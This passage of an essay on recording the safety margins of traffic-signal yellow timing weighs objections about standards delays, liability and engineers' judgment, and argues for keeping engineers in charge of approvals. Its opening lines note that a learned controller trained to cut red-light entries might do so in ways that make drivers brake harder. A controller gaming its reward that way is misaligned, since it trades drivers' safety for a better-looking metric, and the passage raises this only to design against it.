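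If the designers also train the controller to reduce red-light entries, the number of entries becomes a weaker check. The controller might reduce entries in a way that makes more drivers brake hard. At least one monitored measure should therefore stay out of the reward.

### Objections to writing the margin down

Committees may take too long to agree on a standard. ITE took about 13 years to agree on its practice for yellow timing, while a supplier can retrain a controller in days. The European Parliament gave the need to have standards in place first as one reason for the new AI Act dates. But a committee would only have to agree on the fields of the record, which is easier than agreeing on a reaction time for every driver. Cities can begin with contracts in the meantime, although suppliers may then face a different form in each city.

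Liability is harder to dismiss, because after a crash an injured driver's lawyer could point to a document in which the city admitted that its yellow light was not long enough for every driver. For that reason, an agency might prefer to state only the 4.3 seconds. How courts would treat such a record is hard to predict and would vary from place to place.

Leaving out the percentage does not protect any more drivers, though, and safety rules in other fields already acknowledge such limits. Regulation 157 openly classes some collisions as unpreventable by a careful driver. Withholding this kind of information can also look bad afterwards. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted in its report that Boeing had no duty to share its test pilot's 10-second response, but called the company's failure to do so inexcusable.

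The record should explain what "not covered" means. A driver who reacts slowly may enter the intersection a few tenths of a second after the light turns red. The timing is at fault for that driver, but a crash is unlikely. A city can also use the percentage to decide whether more coverage is worth the lost time. At 40 yellows an hour, raising the yellow to 5.2 seconds to allow for the drivers who braked more gently in the field study would take 36 seconds out of each hour.

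Some engineers may also fear losing the freedom to use their judgment. An engineer who knows that drivers come over a hill just before a signal may add half a second that no formula would give. A form can discourage this if engineers fill it in with standard values and stop thinking about the site. Precise numbers can also create false confidence, as the driver models in Regulation 157 did when they were adopted without tests on real near-crashes.

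A good form would have a place to enter the extra half-second and the reason for it. Without a recorded reason, the next engineer may remove the extra time, or an optimizer may treat it as slack. Because some experience is hard to put into words, the record will not capture all of it. That is a reason to keep an engineer in charge of approvals and to limit which settings a learned controller may change.
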